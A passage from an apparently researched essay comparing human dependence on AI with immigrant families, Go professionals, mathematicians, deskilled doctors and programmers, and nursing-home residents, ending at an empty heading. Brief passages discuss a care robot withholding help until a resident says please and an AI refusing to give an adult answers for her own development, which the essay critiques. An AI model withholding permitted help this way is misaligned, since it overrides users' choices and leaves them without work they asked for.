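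This ground rests on what the parents did, so it doesn't depend on whether they have declined. A mother who made the same sacrifices but speaks perfect English has earned the same thanks. Her situation affects only how her children can usefully show their gratitude, perhaps by visiting her or asking her advice.

But gratitude is a poor guide to how much children should do. When Dina struggled with technical language, her father asked why he sent her to school if she couldn't help the family. She rarely refused to interpret, although she thought the stress had damaged her mental health. A child can't owe her parents so much that she has no life of her own, and a nine-year-old surely doesn't owe anyone 15 hours of interpreting a week.

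### Respect, and telling a parent that she is wrong

The third ground is prominent in Confucian ethics, in which *filial piety*, the proper conduct of children towards their parents, is central. In Analects 2.7, Confucius complains that people now think filial piety means feeding one's parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, so feeding one's parents without respect is no different.

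By this standard, a son who promptly translates every letter but makes all his mother's decisions without consulting her is not treating her properly, even though he has met her need and may have repaid what he owes her. The respect in this passage does not depend on decline. A child owes it to a mother of forty as much as to one of eighty, and if anything it is easier to say what it requires when she is forty, because she can still say what she wants.

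However, the Confucian tradition bases this respect on her being a parent, while many people would base it on her being a competent adult, who would deserve the same respect from a stranger. The difference hardly matters inside a family but matters a good deal for AI. If an AI is not humanity's child in any morally important sense, parenthood gives it no reason to respect people, but their competence still does for as long as they have it.

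Children in this tradition can respect their parents without always obeying them. Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* draws on the philosopher Yong Huang to show that children also have a duty to *remonstrate*, or tell their parents when they are wrong. Analects 4.18 says to do this gently, and the Book of Rites recommends a low tone, a pleasant expression and a soft voice. In another text, when the student Zigong supposes that filial piety means obeying one's parents, Confucius calls this shallow and says that a father with a remonstrating child will not fall into improper conduct. Scholars disagree about what the child should do if the parent won't listen. On one reading of 4.18 the child should give way, while on Huang's the child should remain reverent but persist.

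Dina could have followed this advice by telling her father about every risk and then saying, kindly and as often as necessary, that she thought he was making a mistake. Her best defence comes from Xunzi, a later Confucian, who says that a child should disobey when obedience would endanger the parent. But disobeying a parent is different from deceiving one. A father whose son refuses an order knows that his son disagrees and can argue back, but Dina's father never heard her objection, so he couldn't answer it.

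The Confucian stories sometimes approve of acting behind a parent's back. The legendary king Shun married without asking his abusive parents, who would have forbidden it. One reason given in the *Mencius* is that giving up marriage would have made him bitter towards them. Elder takes the story to show that caring for parents can include acting against their preferences and for their real interests. That lesson seems too broad, because Shun was deciding about his own marriage. The story gives Alexa a reason to take the overseas holiday she avoids for fear of being unavailable to her parents, but not a reason to choose their medical treatment.

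Elder's main example comes from a study in which Heather Draper and Tom Sorell asked groups of older people and carers about an imaginary 70-year-old called Nina. Nina has shouted at her daughter since having a stroke, and her care robot will not help her until she says please. Many participants, especially the older ones, thought a mere robot should not try to control her. Elder is more sympathetic to the robot's approach, since it might protect Nina's relationship with her daughter.

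Elder also suggests that a robot could simply object to an insult, and that would be much closer to remonstrance. Withholding help puts pressure on the person who needs it. A boy who won't read out the hospital's letter until his mother apologises is exploiting the fact that she can't read it, rather than trying to persuade her. The more a person depends on her helper, the more she has to fear from such pressure, even if she is as competent as ever.

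### How humanity's position would differ

Immigrant parents raised the children who interpret for them, so they have had years to teach those children what matters and to earn their affection. Several of Narchal and Hembrow's interviewees said they helped out of love. It is doubtful that an AI would feel anything similar, so its developers could not count on the goodwill that makes these arrangements bearable.

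Many of these children become parents themselves. Helen compared helping her parents to making breakfast for her own children, "but a bit in reverse". Someone who may one day need her children's help has a selfish reason to keep up the custom of treating parents well, and she can imagine being the parent who needs help. An AI would never become an ageing human parent. It might be overtaken by a newer AI, but that would give it a similar reason only if it expected the newer AI to follow its example.

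The children are also only somewhat more able than their parents, and only at some things. In the Texan translation test, young people with years of practice judged 82 percent of the easy sentences correctly and 72 percent of the hard ones, when guessing would have got about half right. Their mothers may well know more about work, money and other people, and so may notice when a story doesn't make sense. A suspicious mother can also ask a neighbour or a professional interpreter. If AI were ten times as able as people at everything, people would find it much harder to notice omissions in its account, and they might have nobody to ask except another AI.

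Finally, the parents can learn the language. In the German survey, mothers who spoke better German relied less on their children, although a survey taken at one time can't show whether relying on a child also slows a mother's learning. Even a slow learner has a fixed target, because the German she needs after ten years is almost the same as when she arrived. But if AI keeps making the world more complicated, D could keep rising while people try to catch up.

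## Go players and mathematicians: outperformed by machines without getting worse

An immigrant mother hasn't lost any ability, but she has a shortfall until she learns the language. Professional Go players didn't have even that shortfall when a machine overtook them. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The next day, professionals were as good as before, and they could still do everything their work required because their tournament opponents were other people.

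### Better moves after AlphaGo

Go professionals' games are recorded, so researchers could check how their play changed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, picked its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The human move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance and the human's gave 52, the human move scored 97. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), explains that the program has to be superhuman because one that only matched the players could not detect their improvement.

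The quality of Go play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The researchers adjusted for who was playing, so the rise does not just reflect stronger young players replacing weaker old ones.

They also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not in the records and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that left the known sequences at move 10 scored 50. New sequences get harder to find as the records grow, which pushes the score down over time, but it rose sharply after the programs arrived.

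The table shows the average quality of moves in percentage points of winning chance, with ordinary moves before 2016 set at zero.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Before machines surpassed them, professional Go players lost about 0.6 points on average with the move that departed from known play, and afterwards they lost only about 0.1. Shin and colleagues emphasise this result, but each game has only one such move, so most of the total improvement must have come from ordinary moves.

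An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points over the first 60 moves, of which a player makes 30. Against an opponent who still played as people did before 2016, a player who started with an even chance of winning would have about a 68 percent chance after those 60 moves, by KataGo's estimate. The practical advantage would probably be smaller, since human players can still lose from a good position later.

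Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and so did replies to moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Memorising can't explain all of this, although players might have picked up general habits from the programs without understanding why those habits work.

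The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI, so it doesn't show whether they also got better at finishing games. It compares play before and after 2016 but has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. AI is the most likely cause of the rise, which came suddenly after decades of little change, but the researchers leave open whether AI made players more adventurous and whether being more adventurous made them better.

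AI shot past professional Go players, and then the players improved. In the terms used for the elderly parent, they were diminished relative to AI but not absolutely, at least as a profession.

### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing

Lee told a reporter in 2016 that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more. He retired three years later, at 36. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) lists 18 international and 32 domestic titles over a 24-year career. According to CNN (2019), he explained that even if he became number one through "frantic efforts", there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He attributed his one win against AlphaGo to a probable bug in the program.

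AI may not have been Lee's only reason for retiring. He had hinted at it after losing to the Chinese player Ke Jie that March, according to Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*, and his own words imply that he was no longer number one among humans. An ageing champion might retire anyway when younger players are overtaking him. But the reason Lee gave would hold even if he had been improving every year.

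Lee Sedol told *The New York Times* in 2024 that people used to be in awe of originality and innovation, and that much of that had vanished. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, which covers the interview, says he had retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. In the same paper's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compares learning the game from AI to looking at the answer sheet.

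This can be true even though professionals have been found to play new moves earlier now, and to play them better. A player can find a good new move at home with a program's help and play it the next day, and it will count as novel in the records. Lee is talking about the admiration people felt when nobody could have looked the move up, and more originality of the measurable kind would not bring that back.

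He had lost standing without necessarily losing any skill, and neither retraining nor nursing could have helped with that.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians went through something similar in a few months. In the summer of 2026, AI models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades seemingly every week, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This problem about the equations of fluid flow is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

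Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The announcement was four pages long, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Alpöge withheld a written draft of 250,000 pages because he thought it was "slop" that he shouldn't dump on other mathematicians (Cutts, 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*).

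No mathematician lost any knowledge as a result. But Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, wrote after the September result that he no longer expected anyone ever to need him to prove a theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that two days after that result, the mathematician Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry, and he couldn't get through a single slide without more questions. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that even Alpöge, who had more reason to celebrate than anyone, wrote of losing "a principal guiding light", though he thought the work marked the beginning of something far greater.

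### What the Fields medallists want

Three days after the September announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians see solving them as only a means to understanding.

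The signatories argue that, until now, nobody could solve a famous problem without a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. A machine can supply the answer without anyone going through this process. If companies also rush to announce results, nobody has time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite the earlier work they build on. The signatories fear that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians will break.

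The declaration says that AI could enhance real mathematical study, and that whether it does will depend largely on the people who control it. It doesn't ask AI companies to stop, and it contains no list of demands. Within a week, more than 7,000 people had signed it.

Others thought the medallists were defending their own habits. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, says he fears for his job too. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares the medallists to people who miss browsing library shelves, where they used to find interesting books next to the one they had come for. Readers lost this when they began to search online, and Gans hasn't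 been inside a library for decades.

Gans's comparison works if understanding is a pleasant by-product of proving theorems, just as lucky finds were a by-product of visiting the library. The medallists think understanding is the main purpose of proving theorems. They would say that readers who no longer browse still have the books, whereas mathematicians might be left with a list of true statements that nobody can explain.

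Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answers this in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), pointing out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many people, and no individual can fully absorb it. Groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. The Go evidence partly supports him, since players learned from programs that were never designed to teach them. But a Go player can try out a program's move in his next game, while someone with 17 million lines of Lean has no such quick way to check whether she has understood the idea.

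It also matters whether people can still learn by working on problems that are no longer open. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls learning a lot at about 11 from trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says in part that two cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, which give 12, 18 and 24, which give 6 and 6. He found that for nth powers the differences eventually all equal n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

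Leonhard Euler had solved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so Gowers evidently learned as much from a solved problem as he would have from an open one. But he didn't know it had been solved, and a child who knows that a machine can produce the answer in an hour may not fill as many pages with subtractions.

### The dispute over credit

Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (May 2026) discussed a paper that solved a problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points and listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

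Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. According to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, the declaration argues that AI should augment human creativity in mathematics, not replace it, and calls for transparency, accountability and proper attribution. It also reserves authorship for humans.

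Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post that defends the Leiden position, calls it a political statement rather than a consequence of the concept of an author. That seems right. If authorship records who had the ideas, naming only humans on a proof that an AI found would be inaccurate, and several mathematicians refused to sign for roughly that reason. If it records who will answer for mistakes, leaving the AI out makes sense. In either case, mathematicians whose earlier work the AI drew on have a good claim to citations.

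In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to care less about credit. They want the profession to abandon its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to hire people based on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants to keep academic credit but award it for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. He worries that outsiders will otherwise conclude that machines have made mathematicians obsolete.

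### What elder care would offer them

A family looking after an old woman tries to keep her safe and comfortable and give her company. A mathematician might want that at 85, but at 40 she wants to understand the proof, get credit for her contributions, and belong to a profession that still has students.

An AI that protected her from every hardship would not have given her any of this. Her request is closer to that of an immigrant parent who wants someone to translate a letter from the hospital. It is useful to hear "the Riemann hypothesis is true" or "the doctor says you'll be fine", but neither explains much. She needs the more able party to give her a good explanation at a pace she can follow, and she can use it because her own abilities are intact.

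It is hard for a carer to give someone credit, because giving it out of kindness can undermine it. A son who deliberately loses to his father at chess may give him a pleasant afternoon, but if the father finds out, he will know that he didn't really win. An AI could leave a few theorems for people to prove, or praise their attempts, but mathematicians who knew this would hardly regain the standing that Aaronson thinks they have lost. An AI can treat people with respect and cite their work accurately, but its kindness can't restore their place at the top.

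It also does not obviously owe them that place. Lee had no right to remain unbeaten, and no mathematician had a right to be the one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The medallists have a stronger case on explanation, citation and the training of students, because AI developers can provide for these without pretending that the machines are weaker than they are.

### Fixed rules and a human league

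Go may be a misleading guide to the rest of life, because its rules don't change and its organisers decide who may compete. Just as people still hold footraces although cars are faster, they still hold human Go tournaments although programs play better, so professionals only have to beat other people.

The fixed rules don't stop a player from falling behind. If everyone else studies with a program, a professional who refuses to will start losing, even though his play is as good as ever. In the human league, D rises with the skill of the other players. Shin and colleagues' averages don't show how many players fell behind this way.

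The human league matters more, but it didn't protect what Lee valued, which was being the best player, human or machine. He could have kept playing human opponents for prizes in tournaments closed to programs, but winning those wouldn't have made him better than the programs.

Mathematics lacks even this protection. People could still play new games of Go after AlphaGo won, but a theorem needs proving only once, and if a machine proves it first, mathematicians have one fewer open problem. Mathematicians can still set up something like a league, and students at the California Institute of Technology have tried. In August 2026 they planned a 40-hour "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, and Anthropic agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits. Several thousand people quickly signed an open letter against it, partly because they worried that AI companies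 would take the credit for talented students' work. Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, and the students then changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Teams could still use AI, but they no longer had to be the first to prove a result. The students began listing existing proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one of more than 250 pages.

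This works as long as someone will pay for understanding, as universities may for a while. A protected league for accountants is harder to imagine, because a client wants her tax return to be right and has little reason to pay extra for a human to do it more slowly. The Go evidence shows that people can be far behind machines and still improve, but not that they will keep their jobs or income.

People in other fields may not improve as Go players did. A Go professional can study with a program but can't consult it during a match, so he has to learn to play well without it. Most people who work with AI can use it while they work, so they may have much less reason to learn.

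## Endoscopists and programmers: when help from a machine erodes skill

Unlike a Go professional in a match, a doctor can use AI while she works. In a colonoscopy, she passes a camera through a patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. If doctors get used to the boxes and then find fewer adenomas without them than they used to, their skill will have declined in absolute terms, as the comparison with an elderly parent assumed.

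### Polish doctors with the software switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced this kind of software late in 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that used the software only on some days, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

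With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies. That rate was higher than their unaided rate in the same months, but no higher than their unaided rate before the software arrived. If the drop was real, the software was partly making up for a loss it had caused. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

But the drop may have had other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed appointments to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI in London, suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years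 of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their early rates were high by chance.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They saw almost no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these are too rare for a study this size to rule out a change.

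Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

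| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed reliably better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. But the less experienced doctors had practised for well over a year in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

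Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre with the software in half its examination rooms and found no decline in the other rooms over three years. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors working without the software found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. The letter suggests that the boxes the software draws direct doctors' attention to trivial growths. That would be a serious fault in the software, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had lost a skill.

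Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between Poland and Norway. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Someone who expects a box to appear may scan the screen less actively, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. On this account, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit that they could drop. An adenoma missed out of habit is as dangerous as one missed through incompetence, but if so, the Polish result is weak evidence that experts permanently lose what they know.

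### Programmers who never learned the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code every week, more than half of whom had been programming for at least seven years. Participants did two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. A randomly chosen half of the participants had an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

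The AI group scored about 50 percent and the others about 65, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. People without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

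| What people did | Number | Minutes taken | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began by asking questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had AI find and fix the faults | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

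The 12 people who used AI to understand the code did at least as well as those who had no AI. Those who had it write everything finished two and a half minutes faster than those who asked only about concepts, but learned much less. However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, and curious people might ask more questions and learn more anyway. The groups had only two to seven people, so one or two unusual scores could also change the results.

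Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what they would remember a year later. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but make it harder for them to learn anything new.

Other experiments have had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had Americans practise fractions for about 15 minutes. They gave some of them an AI assistant, then took it away without warning. In the larger of their two experiments on fractions, with 585 participants, the AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others solved 77 percent. Those who said they had mostly asked AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The people who mostly asked for answers had done about as well as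 everyone else on a test at the start.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) found that 55 computing students wrote better code with ChatGPT than with a web search but remembered less about it. Two days later, the ChatGPT users scored 39 percent on a recall test and the web searchers scored 52 percent. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with.

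At least one study found a contrary result. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people with less education did slightly better on a follow-up exercise if they had used AI beforehand, and nobody did worse. But the exercise followed immediately and did not involve applying the same skills to a new task, so it was a weak test of learning.

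### Three ways for humanity to become less able

Humanity could lose ability because trained people lose skills, because a new generation never acquires them, or because a society loses the institutions that taught them. Individuals get worse only in the first case.

The clearest sign that a generation may be learning less comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving objects on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 percent among college students and 31 percent among high-school students, but hardly changed among ten-year-olds. The trend did not appear in supervised tests, where students could not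 use a chatbot.

The researchers then looked at randomly chosen questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, though the fall could be as small as 2 percent or as large as 44. A 25 percent fall would take students from 70 percent correct to about 64 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using a chatbot, and four of the five researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Still, it is hard to think of anything except AI that would make students worse at word problems only in supervised tests.

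Suppose that everyone in a profession has an ability of 100 and works for 40 years, but those who join from now on reach only 80. If a fortieth of the profession retires and is replaced each year, average ability falls to 90 after 20 years and to 80 after 40. The profession has declined in absolute terms although no member has become less able, so a researcher who retested the same people each year would find no decline.

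During those 40 years, a newcomer can still learn from someone at 100. Afterwards nobody at that level is left to teach her, and whatever the experts never wrote down is lost. The Fields medallists fear this kind of break between generations of mathematicians. It could also happen in ordinary jobs, where beginners learn by doing simple work alongside people who are good at harder work.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built an economic model of how this might happen. In the model, novices learn by working alongside experts, and the best experts can each teach several novices. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately. But if it moves novices away from the best experts, they learn less, which can slow later growth and leave people worse off overall, even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. These results are theoretical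 and have not been drawn from observed cases.

A decline of this kind would be easy to miss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current measurements of AI's effects mostly track how people use existing skills, not whether beginners are acquiring them. The profession in the example could become more productive every year for 40 years because its machines were improving faster than its members were being replaced.

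### Russell's cruise ship and Rousse's reply

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the end of this process "human enfeeblement". He warns that AI could take over more and more work until people no longer know how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks technology alone can't prevent this, and that people would need a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability.

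Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks Russell has found the right danger but misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse worries that people could lose the capacity to *care* about things. He means a set of skills, rather than affection, that people keep up by using them: being struck by something that matters, putting a vague unease into words, committing oneself without knowing how things will turn out, and making and keeping promises with others.

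For example, women who had put up with mistreatment at work could organise against it more easily once they had the phrase "sexual harassment". Rousse fears that people who let AI draft all their arguments will get less practice at finding such words. An assistant that always recommends the best option also gives people fewer occasions to take a risk on something, and one that arranges everybody's meetings gives them fewer occasions to make requests and promises. He wants designers to support these skills instead of "catering" to what users want at the moment.

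Rousse offers no measurements, and the experiments provide only hints. Students who used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of their submitted code their own, compared with 81 percent for students who searched the web. In Liu and colleagues' larger experiment on fractions, people who had asked AI for answers later skipped 13 percent of the problems, compared with 7 percent for those who had worked without AI. But the researchers had told everyone that wrong answers carried no penalty, and someone who skips a fraction in a paid online study may still care a great deal about her children or garden. People often hand over one task so that they can attend to another. To support Rousse's claim, a study would have to find that people who delegate a lot become less involved in the activities they were making time for.

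Still, his argument adds something to Russell's. The passengers on the cruise ship could learn to sail if they wanted to, at least while there were books and a few old sailors on board. But if they had also stopped caring who ran the ship, they would have no reason to learn.

### Is it a sensible trade?

Many people have lost skills without regret. Few adults can do long division in their heads as quickly as a Victorian clerk, and hardly anyone thinks humanity is weaker for it. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accountants, who could look for better tax strategies once software did their calculations. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and about 37 percent described doing work with AI that they couldn't do before. These are the developers' own reports, from a company that sells AI tools, but a new ability can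 surely be worth more than the one it replaces. Allan Tucker of Brunel University described one side of the argument about colonoscopy to Science Media Centre Spain as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

This is often right. In terms of H and D, losing a skill causes no shortfall if the skill is no longer needed. Mental arithmetic is a favourable case, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and anyone who doubts a result can check it on another calculator. A person also needs only a rough idea of the answer to notice that she has pressed the wrong key.

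The programmers' case is less favourable because they did worst at finding faults, the skill they would need to check what AI had written. An accountant who can't add may still notice an absurd tax bill, but a programmer who has never understood Trio may not know what to look for. If we take the figures at face value, the loss of skill also looks like a poor trade in the Polish clinics, since doctors using the software found no more than they had once found alone.

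AI may become so reliable that human checking adds nothing. Programming would then resemble arithmetic, and insisting that people learn it for safety's sake would waste their time. But if nobody could program, society would lose the ability to take that work back from AI. That loss may be acceptable for one skill. It is much harder to accept for all skills at once, because people would have none left with which to judge whether the arrangement still suits them.

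It also matters who decides to trade a skill for a machine's help. A woman who stops doing sums in her head has made that choice for herself, but when a school stops teaching a subject, it decides for the children.

### Whether falling behind leads to getting worse

Being outperformed by a machine does not itself make people less able, and Go professionals improved after machines overtook them. But it can do so by discouraging practice. The further AI pulls ahead, the more time and quality people lose by doing a task themselves, so fewer of them will do it. Beginners have the least reason to, because the machine is better than they are from the first day and they have no skill yet to be proud of. Falling behind AI therefore does tend to lead to an absolute decline in human skill, mainly through people who never learn, and mainly where they can use AI whenever they like. The experiments support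 the first step of this argument, that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Whether the effect lasts for decades and spreads to whole professions is still a guess.

Unlike ageing, which people can only delay, this process has no biological cause. One way to prevent it is to keep some occasions on which people must perform unaided and have something to lose, such as a Go match, which a player who hasn't prepared will lose. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two of them can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in skill, depending on whether AI replaced their practice or added to it. His findings suggest that contests that ban AI can reveal the difference. Time away from AI may not be enough on its own, since the Polish doctors did worse on the days they worked without it.

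Another option is for the assistant to offer hints or explanations before answers, since people who asked for those mostly kept their ability to work alone. But an adult who wants an answer may have a good reason, and an AI that refuses for the sake of her development is treating her like a pupil. It would be better to let her choose a learning mode in advance, as some AI companies already do. Nursing-home staff face a similar problem with residents who could still dress themselves if given enough time.

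Neither measure would maintain the supply of teachers. A firm benefits immediately from automating its simplest work, but having fewer experts may hurt other firms 20 years later, so few firms will pay to train beginners they don't need. Hospitals, universities or governments would have to pay for junior posts whose main purpose is to train people to do the job.

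## Nursing-home residents and the difference between chosen and induced dependence

A nursing-home aide can dress a stiff old man in five minutes, or stand by for twenty while he does it himself. If she dresses him every morning, he may stop being able to do it, and it will be hard to tell how much of the loss came from age and how much from the help. It may also be hard to tell whether he chose to be dressed or put up with it because she was in a hurry. The claim that humanity is choosing to depend on AI raises the same questions, and researchers have studied them in nursing homes for decades.

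### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published an experiment on whether help can make old people less able. The blogger oc1dean (2018) reproduces the abstract in *induced disability in nursing home*. Avorn and Langer randomly assigned 72 residents, whose average age was 78, to three groups, and tested how well they could do a simple jigsaw puzzle. One group had four training sessions with a lot of help, another had four with encouragement but very little help, and the third had none. All three groups then took the test again.

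The encouraged residents completed more of the puzzle than before, while the helped residents completed less than before and less than the people who had no sessions. The encouraged residents were also the fastest group, and the helped residents were the slowest. The helped residents found the puzzle harder than the encouraged residents did and seemed less confident.

Lack of practice could explain why the helped residents didn't improve, but not why they fell behind people who hadn't practised either. Avorn and Langer suggest *learned helplessness*, or giving up after finding that one's efforts make no difference. The residents may also have got used to being helped and waited for it. In that case, they might have recovered quickly once they realised that no help was coming.

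The evidence is not strong. The five comparisons in the abstract have P values between 0.02 and 0.06. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All five comparisons point the same way, but they come from the same 72 people, so they aren't five separate confirmations. The experiment also involved only four sessions with a jigsaw, which is very different from being dressed by someone else for two years.

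### What staff respond to

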